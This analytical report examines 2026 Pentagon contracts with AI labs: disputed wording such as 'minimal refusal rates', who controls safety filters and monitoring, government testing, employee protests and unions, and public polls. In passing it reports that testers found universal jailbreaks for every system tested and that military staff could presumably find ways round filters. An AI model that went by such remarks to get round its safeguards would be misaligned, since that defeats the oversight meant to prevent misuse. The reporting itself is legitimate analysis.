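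Contract lawyers generally use "shall" for a duty and "should" for something closer to advice. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The phrase about human oversight is also ambiguous. It could qualify only the part about weapons, or it could also permit mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it. Google's wording goes further than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes target selection, but as a statement of intent it offers little protection if nobody can enforce it.

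The deals differ more clearly in who controls the filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety systems, while Google must change its own on request. If both descriptions are right, OpenAI could block a request the Pentagon considered lawful, while the Pentagon could ask Google to remove such a block. Some changes would be harmless, such as stopping a filter from rejecting a translation because the original mentions explosives. The reported terms do not make clear whether Google could refuse a more troubling request.

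In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said that providing commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. The spokesperson gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of Google's government work, and repeated the company's commitment to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. Google was describing what it believes the military should do, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement what Google could do if the military acted otherwise.

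### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept began reporting on its 400-plus pages of contract documents, which cover the 2025 deals with all four labs and some later amendments. Biddle found that besides selling the Pentagon software, the labs agreed to comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises, and could receive briefings on military missions and threats. OpenAI's February 27 amendment lets its engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

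The most contested phrase is in an updated OpenAI contract numbered P00003, which defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, that indicates OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version with the same number. Three weeks later, OpenAI publicly promised not to give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off".

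OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier Pentagon draft and told The Intercept, "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it". The Pentagon also said the document was a draft, released in error, and that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's statement would still be true if the phrase had been in an older version that the two sides later replaced, but Evans's would not.

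There are reasons to doubt the explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, none of the released pages is marked as a draft, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the executed version. But agencies make mistakes with large document releases, and a draft and a final version could easily share a number. The government's lawyer promised to provide the correct version, which would settle the matter, but gave no date. OpenAI did not release the full contract either.

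The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". It could instead mean a model that seldom rejects legitimate work by mistake. Anthropic has said publicly that it built Claude Gov to refuse less often when handling classified material. A lab can reduce refusals substantially without enabling mass surveillance.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for low refusal rates in the contract. That fits Hegseth's January memorandum, which told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The request would have limited OpenAI's freedom to make models refuse, which its defense of the deal relies on heavily. If Evans is right, OpenAI successfully resisted that pressure at least once, which is a modest point in its favor.

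The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the disputed phrase, but the government redacted all of its text, along with all of a section called "System Oversight". That second section might show whether OpenAI controls its safety stack, or it might give oversight to the Pentagon. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about their current terms because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

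Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the papers cast "some doubt" on the labs' claimed limits, since the companies had agreed to help with "autonomous systems" and later claimed to have firm red lines against autonomous weapons. The doubt is reasonable, but "autonomous systems" also includes things like self-driving supply trucks, which the labs could build without breaking any of their red lines.

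### Whether a lab would notice a breach

Constantin reported in April that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, Amodei replied that he did not know.

thezvi, drawing partly on private sources, gives a different picture, in which Anthropic's engineers worked alongside the military and could monitor queries. Anthropic had a motive to understate its access in court, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage its own model. Still, the government did not rebut the company's evidence, and a false statement to a court is risky. The court version is more likely to be right about what Anthropic could see routinely, although an engineer on site may sometimes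 have seen more.

OpenAI had the opposite motive, because it was defending an unpopular deal and needed to appear able to see much of how its models were used. It claims that its cloud setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspicious. A company that runs a model in the cloud can monitor it better than one that hands over a copy. But OpenAI has not explained which records its cleared staff can read or what they may report to colleagues without a clearance.

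Even complete access to the queries might not reveal a breach. If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which devices stayed overnight near a military base, the model and its classifiers may lack the information to determine whether the phones belong to Americans, whether a broker sold the data, or whether the analyst has a warrant. A lab could spot a request to build files on thousands of named citizens, but it could not spot every step of a surveillance program that the military divides into small tasks.

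Cloud-only deployment has a similar limit as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device, so a cloud model could not power one. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weaker one for a system that picks targets on a server and sends instructions to weapons elsewhere. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the distinction between cloud and device made little difference because any such use of its models would run in the cloud.

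Google's statement mentions access to its models "including on Google infrastructure", which would make some monitoring technically possible, but it is unknown whether the contract allows it.

### Whether a lab could stop a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, "as with any contract", if the government broke the terms. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, considers this a poor substitute for control. By the time a lab ends a contract, the military has already done whatever the lab objected to. Termination also withdraws the model from everyone using it under the contract, including people scheduling repairs, so a lab would hesitate to terminate over a single suspicious case.

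The government also decides first what is lawful. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and the usual remedy is money, often months or years later. The labs may lack even these protections. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of deal for prototypes that falls outside the standard procurement rules. Tillipman could not tell in March whether OpenAI's classified agreement was the same type. The papers released in September suggest that it was, since they present the classified deployment as an amendment to the 2025 deal. If so, OpenAI's rights in a dispute would depend on the terms it negotiated, which it has not disclosed.

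Putting a legal limit in a contract still has some value. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that OpenAI generally could not sue to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that surveillance that violated the amendment had also breached its contract.

A lab's threat to leave works only if the customer needs the lab and can't make it stay. In March the military depended heavily on Claude, and Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to cut off access. By September the Pentagon had other suppliers, so a threat to leave may have had little effect. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic and that relying on a single model was a mistake.

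OpenAI's stronger argument is that its safety stack can block a prohibited request as it arrives, so the company doesn't have to wait for a breach. Tillipman agrees that this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, but she is unsure what happens when it blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. One clause lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters. No published text establishes which prevails. According to thezvi, negotiators cared so much about the wording because some of them believed that a lab that had accepted "all lawful use" could not legally build a model to refuse lawful requests. The March amendment may help OpenAI because it gives the company a written basis for blocking some kinds of surveillance.

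In practice, the outcome may depend on how much the government and OpenAI need each other. Tillipman quotes Altman telling staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Filters can also fail. Transformer cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers found universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, for every system they tested. Military staff with time and expertise could presumably find some too, although they might leave traces if the models run on OpenAI's own servers.

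The table applies the four questions to the main promises. The entries for OpenAI's monitoring and filters rest on the company's own account.

| Promise | Is the text public? | Does it bind the government? | Can the lab see a breach? | What can the lab do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no mass domestic surveillance | Excerpts, including the March wording; no signed copy | Probably, but only against "intentional" surveillance, and the Pentagon interprets the law first | Partly, through cloud monitoring and cleared staff | Block requests, if its control of the filters holds; end the contract |
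| OpenAI: no directing of autonomous weapons | Excerpt | Only where law or policy already requires human control | Partly; it may not know what happens after the model answers | Keep models off devices; block requests; end the contract |
| OpenAI: no high-stakes automated decisions | Excerpt | Only where the rules already require human approval | Partly | Block requests; end the contract |
| OpenAI: no use by Pentagon intelligence agencies | No, only a description | Unknown | Perhaps, by controlling accounts; harder if another office runs the query | Refuse access; end the contract |
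| Google: no mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | No, only a press report | Doubtful, given "should not" and the lack of a veto | Unknown | Unknown; it must help adjust filters on request |
| Anthropic, before the designation: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No contract text; court records describe the limits | Yes, even where the use would be lawful | No, by its own account | Object, withhold new versions or end the relationship; it could not shut off a deployed model |

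OpenAI's argument that its deal was stronger than Anthropic's has some basis. Anthropic had the firmest restrictions, but OpenAI claims the best means of enforcement, and a lab that can monitor and block requests may prevent more harm than one that has a strict clause but cannot see how its model is used. However, most of OpenAI's advantage lies in parts of its contract that the public cannot read, while outsiders can examine much of Anthropic's position in court records. Google's reported terms are weaker than either company's.

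An independent lawyer with access to the whole contract could resolve many of these doubts without revealing military secrets. Nolan reports that outside analysts and some OpenAI staff asked for such a review in March. The government may also need better access. In an academic article, Tillipman (2026) concludes that the government is buying AI in ways that leave it without adequate transparency or audit rights.

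### Government testing as evidence for safety claims

Secrecy makes military contracts hard to verify, but ties to government can also produce evidence that no private researcher could supply about a model. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Testers can't tell whether a chatbot gives dangerous help with a bomb unless they know which details are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is classified.

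In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists tested whether Claude could reveal information useful for building a weapon. They also helped Anthropic develop a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

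This is better support for a safety claim than Anthropic's word alone, because people who knew what to look for took part. But while the NNSA and Anthropic saw the detailed results, everyone else had to rely mainly on Anthropic's summary. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because they lack the agency's knowledge. They can reasonably believe that Anthropic took nuclear misuse seriously enough to ask for expert help, but they can be much less certain how well the classifier would handle a patient and knowledgeable attacker.

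Two civilian bodies test a wider range of dangers: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US body test major new models before and after release. Later that year the two bodies jointly tested a version of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. In 2025 the US body found that flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws and then described them publicly.

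Unflattering results like these are more useful to outsiders than praise, since a lab would not choose to advertise them. The British finding about universal jailbreaks, for example, gives readers a reason to discount any lab's claims about its filters, including OpenAI's claims about its Pentagon deal. But only the lab and the testers see the full results. Other officials may see some of them, and the public usually gets a summary with the dangerous details removed. The 2024 agreements were also voluntary and gave the American institute no power to stop a release.

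Little of this evidence supports the case for defense work. A lab does not need a Pentagon contract to have a civilian institute test its models, and Anthropic's nuclear work began before its 2025 Pentagon award. Close ties to national-security agencies may make such cooperation easier, for example because more staff already hold clearances, but a lab with those ties could still refuse the tests.

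The tests are also relevant mainly to catastrophic-risk commitments. They can show that a model gives little help with building a nuclear weapon, or that its safeguards fail under attack. A good result cannot show that the lab would delay a model that did badly, and no test can show whether an agency will use a model to monitor Americans.

The Pentagon can also run its own tests before it deploys a model. Commanders could learn a lot about the model's reliability from those tests, but the public gets almost no evidence from them, because the Pentagon has little reason to publish the weaknesses of a system it uses in war. The Pentagon also has an interest in models that rarely refuse, so a model could pass its tests partly because it lacks safeguards that a civilian examiner would want to find.

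Khlaaf doubts the labs' skill at forecasting risks for the Pentagon. She told Biddle that independent assessments would serve the public better, because a company that reports on itself has a conflict of interest. The civilian institutes come closer to that independence, but they belong to governments that also buy AI and want their national industries to succeed.

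## What lab employees and AI researchers did and said

Most outsiders have to judge the labs' military contracts from excerpts and leaks, but employees also hear managers explain a deal and can compare the explanation with what those managers told them before. Since 2018, staff at Google and OpenAI have signed letters, held sit-ins, resigned and tried to unionize over military work. Some of these protests are evidence that defense contracts damage trust inside a lab. But many protesters thought the work itself was wrong and would have objected even if they had believed everything their employer told them.

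### From Project Maven to the letter to Pichai

Google's employees won their first big dispute over military work. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, the drone-footage contract, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in 20 signed. The contract was worth only a few million dollars. Google let it expire in March 2019, and other companies took over the work.

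In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024, Google employees who wanted the company to end the contract held sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired about 50 employees over the following days. The company said all of them had been involved in the disruption, while the organizers said some were bystanders.

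In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5% of its staff, signed a letter arguing that military work violated Google's AI principles. They asked their leaders to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them from regaining access. Employees told TIME in August 2024 that they had seen no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google removed the relevant principles.

In February 2026 an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to hold to Anthropic's two red lines. By the evening of February 26, the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon the next day. The letter had nearly 900 signers by March 10, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees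 back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

In the last of the letters, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. A third of them stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They sent the letter on April 27, 2026, the day Google signed its classified deal. About a thousand people had signed by early May, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

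| Episode | Main demand | Who took part | Rough share of staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract | About 4,000 signers; at least 12 resigned | 5% of Alphabet | Google let the contract expire and published its AI principles |
| Nimbus sit-ins, April 2024 | End the contract with Israel | Dozens of protesters | Under 0.1% of Alphabet | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
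| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Cut off military users | About 200 signers | 5% of DeepMind | No change |
| "We Will Not Be Divided," February 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | About 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI | 0.4% of Alphabet; at least 1% of OpenAI | Both companies signed classified deals |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | 580 signers, later about 1,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% of Alphabet | Google signed anyway |
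| DeepMind union drive, from May 2026 | Restore the 2018 pledges; outside ethics oversight; a right to refuse work | Union members in London, 98% of whom voted in favor | The union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people | Google declined voluntary recognition; a ballot was still ahead in December |

The shares of employees who signed in 2026 understate support among people who build AI, because most of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees do other work. Still, the share of the company's employees who signed the Maven petition was about ten times the share who had signed the letter to Pichai at its peak.

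More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in court by filing a brief hours after it sued. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would make the American AI industry less competitive. Someone could believe that without having a view on whether Anthropic keeps its promises, so the brief is weak evidence that rivals' staff trust the company. Dean had also publicly condemned mass surveillance, but Google accepted the Pentagon's terms seven weeks later, which suggests that even senior employees have limited influence over such decisions.

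### Why employees lost leverage

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs across the industry have made workers easier to ignore. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. The firings over Nimbus presumably made people more cautious too.

Giving in to employees also became much more expensive for Google. Abandoning Maven had cost it a few million dollars. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and the 2026 US defense budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. By April 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon's terms also risked being designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic had been. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's leaders could argue that they were only doing what their competitors had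 done.

One DeepMind researcher thought that employees had only ever had influence by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). If so, a protest of the same size will achieve less as military contracts grow, even if managers respect their staff as much as they did in 2018.

Fear and closed mailing lists don't fully explain the lower numbers. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures demanding protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google's workers can evidently still organize on the scale of the Maven protest when their jobs are at stake. Fewer of them may care as strongly about military contracts. Many also didn't know about the classified deal because,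 according to the anonymous researcher, Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the deal or had signed it.

OpenAI's employees may have had more success. The company reworked its surveillance clause within days of signing, after complaints from staff and a customer boycott. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether staff or customers had more influence, and the press coverage may have embarrassed its leaders enough to act without pressure from either.

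### The union drive in London

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek formal recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. They hoped to form the first union at a leading AI lab. Only CWU members could vote, so the percentage is a poor guide to the views of the whole office.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) reported that employees found senior executives unwilling to engage seriously in the talks. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support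 for a ballot of the workforce. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

A yes vote might not give employees much say over military contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers consider bargaining limited to matters like hours and holiday pay. Their view has some basis, since British law by default requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holidays. To win anything more, the organizers would have to persuade the company or threaten to strike.

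Organizers told Steinhorn that much of the drive's early motivation was the Israeli military's use of Google technology in Gaza, so the drive was not simply a response to the Pentagon deal. One organizer had joined because of a broader worry that AI was helping authoritarian governments, and counted the current US administration among them.

### Objecting to the work and doubting the promises

Most of the protest texts combine a moral objection with a complaint about credibility, in different proportions. The moral objection is that Google should not help any army, and no contract term or monitoring system would remove it. The complaint about credibility is that management cannot keep its promises about military work, and it can come from an employee who would accept some of that work.

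The Maven petition's argument was mainly moral, and it opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". But its signers also responded to an executive's assurance that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They pointed out that the military could easily use it for those tasks once Google had handed it over.

The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" objected to two specific uses and seem to have had some faith in their leaders. They asked the two companies to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, which assumes that the companies had been refusing. Their main worry was that the Pentagon would play the labs against each other by making each fear that the others would give in. They were unsure whether the labs would act on their good intentions under competition, and OpenAI's deal the next day suggested that this doubt was justified.

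By April the complaint at Google was largely about verification. The signers of the letter to Pichai asked Google to turn down all classified work, including harmless jobs such as translation, rather than asking again for Anthropic's two red lines. They said harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They would not have needed to ask for so much if they had trusted Google's contract to exclude those uses. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed, told Bloomberg that managers had mostly responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust them to sign good contracts.

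Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who criticized Google's wording as unenforceable, made a similar complaint in public and added, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this." The anonymous researcher was more troubled by Google's secrecy. The company had sent staff a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not mention the new contract. A lab could deserve this criticism even if the military never misused its models.

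Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, quit because of the company's Pentagon deal, according to Nolan. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her objection was partly moral, but also about how OpenAI made the decision. Altman had already conceded that OpenAI rushed the agreement.

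The DeepMind union's demands are probably the best evidence that some employees no longer rely on management's word. The union wants Google to restore its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance, and it also wants an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google has already withdrawn the pledges once, so it makes sense to ask for protections that management could not withdraw as easily.

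Almost all of these complaints concern military use and how openly managers discuss it. The protesters did not argue that a lab with a Pentagon contract would skip its tests for dangerous capabilities or release a model too early. One of the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn thought that AI workers in the United States cared more about AI's threat to human existence than about contracts with defense departments. If so, many American researchers may judge the labs mainly on commitments that the military deals do not involve.

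### What employees can and cannot see

Employees are good witnesses to how a lab makes decisions because they know whether managers consulted anyone and what those managers had said the year before. Turner's summary of Google's terms agrees with the press report about them, but he may have relied on that report rather than seen the contract, so his summary may not be useful confirmation.

Lab employees know much less about how the military uses a model than about the model itself. The letter to Pichai rests on this point, since its signers said they would not know about harmful uses on classified networks. An engineer who predicts abuse understands the technology better than most people do, but usually has no more information than they have about the Pentagon's conduct.

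Protesters are also self-selected. People who approve of a contract have little reason to write a letter about it, because the company is already doing what they want. A letter signed by 0.5% of the workforce does not show what the rest think. Former employees may want to justify leaving, and union organizers want their campaign to succeed. The letters show at most that a substantial number of well-informed people, some of them senior, had serious objections.

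But employees' silence is not evidence that they are satisfied either, because their contracts may stop them from criticizing the company. Liguori later resigned, saying that Google's military contracts did not guarantee enough human oversight of automated killing, and made public a DeepMind employment contract that bars researchers from sharing negative opinions of the company for life. Other researchers challenged the clause, warning that it could suppress concerns about safety, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reports that by December the company was also considering changes to existing contracts.

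In June 2024, before the Pentagon deals, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details of what was going wrong. That made their warning hard to evaluate, though people bound by such agreements could be expected to leave out details.

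Clauses that bar researchers from criticizing a lab after they leave make every kind of safety commitment harder to check, because outsiders lose one of the few ways to learn that the lab has broken a promise. A lab that wanted people to believe its promises would gain more from dropping such a clause than from publishing another statement of principles.

### Surveys of engineers and researchers

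Surveys reach some people who never sign letters. Three good ones predate ChatGPT, so they describe the profession before the current labs became widely known.

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. Only about a quarter of respondents felt negative about working with the Pentagon, and the rest divided fairly evenly between positive and neutral. Those in favor were most attracted by interesting problems and access to resources they could not get elsewhere. The most compelling reason against was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. Respondents were much happier with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones.

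Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Most of them strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they were much less opposed to work on military logistics. They had a lot of trust in scientific and international organizations to develop AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. A lab that works closely with the military is therefore working with an institution that many researchers trusted less than the lab itself, but the survey did not test whether such work would reduce their trust in the lab.

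In *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND study, Ryseff and colleagues surveyed software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors, along with graduates of top computer science departments. They found no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, although about a third of the Silicon Valley respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. These engineers also trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials. The survey took place years before the labs signed their classified deals, so the deals cannot explain all of the distrust that employees expressed in 2026.

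Managers were, if anything, keener on military work than engineers were. Bowne's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, drew on surveys and interviews with decision-makers at AI firms. He concluded that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and that the Pentagon's procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne was serving in the US military at the time and wanted to help it attract such firms, so he may have been inclined to look for problems that better contracts could fix.

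The surveys suggest that open letters exaggerate how many technical people oppose defense work in general, but represent opinion on autonomous weapons fairly well. None of the surveys included a question about whether a company's military contracts made respondents less likely to believe its other safety promises. A survey of lab employees that included this question would be more useful than another open letter.

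### Hiring and retention

If defense work made employees distrust a lab, we would expect more of them to leave and fewer people to apply. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Kalinowski and Liguori resigned, and DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that their human resources department worries a great deal about losing researchers. But competitors constantly try to hire DeepMind's staff, so the company would worry about departures even without military contracts.

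Anthropic's success in hiring is not good evidence that its refusal attracted engineers. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, but that was before the two companies won their Pentagon awards and later fell out over them. To credit the refusal, one would have to show that the flow of engineers increased after February 2026 and that nothing else, such as the prospect of valuable shares, explains the increase.

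### How experts rate the labs overall

The AI Safety Index, the best-known independent rating of the labs, gives little direct weight to defense work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes the index, and outside experts grade companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. None of these is specifically about military customers, but a contract could affect a grade indirectly, for example if reviewers thought it revealed poor governance.

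In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. All four had won the same kind of Pentagon award that July, so whether a lab worked for the military does not explain the difference in grades. Anthropic was already at the top before it refused the Pentagon's terms, so a good grade since then would not be evidence that the refusal had helped.

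Anthropic's refusal did not keep all of its researchers confident in its approach to catastrophic risk. Jacob Coxon announced on September 9, 2026, that he had resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #81* (2026). One resignation is weak evidence about a large company, but unlike Kalinowski, Coxon left the lab that had resisted the Pentagon, and he left over a danger that has little to do with military contracts.

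*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, came out on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also says Anthropic uses safety branding to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The center's announcement specifically mentioned the revised Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

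*AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about extinction from AI. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. They probably had different reasons for signing. An accelerationist's signature, for example, may reflect resentment of Anthropic's lobbying rather than a loss of trust in its safety tests, which he may never have wanted.

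The statement's signers judged Anthropic on what it had done about self-improving AI, its own pledges and regulation. The statement does not mention the Pentagon, surveillance or weapons, and its signers neither praised the company for its refusal nor criticized it for its years of military work. Many prominent researchers were still willing to call Anthropic unsafe nine months after that refusal, the most public sacrifice any lab had made for a use restriction.

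So the refusal did not give Anthropic general protection against doubts about its safety commitments. It is harder to tell whether it gave some protection, because more people might have signed the statement if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and people who trusted the company more because of the refusal would not have signed. The statement singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", though the signers accuse its rivals of taking part in the same race. Jordan and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which hypocrites attract more anger than people who do the same thing but never condemned it.

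The word "quietly" is a little unfair, because Anthropic published a lot about its revised policy. The signers have a stronger case on substance. Withdrawing the promise to pause gave people a reason to doubt Anthropic's catastrophic-risk commitments, and refusing to help with surveillance does not remove that reason.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written in October, the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with "bold stands" and with making substantial sacrifices to do things he appreciates. He considers its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. In his view, a lab can be better than all the alternatives and still not be good enough for the problem it is working on.

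## What opinion polls show

Between February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and March 12, five national polls asked whether AI companies may limit what the military does with their models. In all five, more Americans leaned toward the companies than toward the Pentagon. But none of the published results shows whether people expected any lab to keep its promises.

### Five polls on the dispute

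The earliest results appear in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. ITIF commissioned the poll from the research company Morning Consult, which did the interviews the day before Amodei's public refusal.

Two advocacy groups with a stake in the subject sponsored polls in March. Morning Consult also ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, is the former Army official who doubted OpenAI's promise about intelligence agencies. The group's announcement, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), mentions that Carson and a colleague had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation. Data for Progress conducted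 the other poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns against warrantless surveillance and presented the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

No advocacy group sponsored the other two polls. One is the regular survey by The Economist/YouGov (2026). The other is Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), for which the firm names no outside sponsor.

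| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents decided | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25; 1,976 adults | Whether AI companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% may restrict; 29% must give full access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | What the government should do if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons | 41% negotiate; 16% ban the company from US business; 12% require it to allow the uses; 31% not sure |
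| Demand Progress | March 6–8; 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access | 53% no for military operations; 66% no for analyzing Americans' personal data |
| The Economist/YouGov | March 6–9; 1,563 adult citizens | Whether the military should be able to use AI tools "any way it wants" or companies should be able to restrict them | 44% companies; 25% military; 32% not sure |
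| Change Research | March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters | Whether they side with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% Anthropic; 31% Hegseth; 21% not sure |

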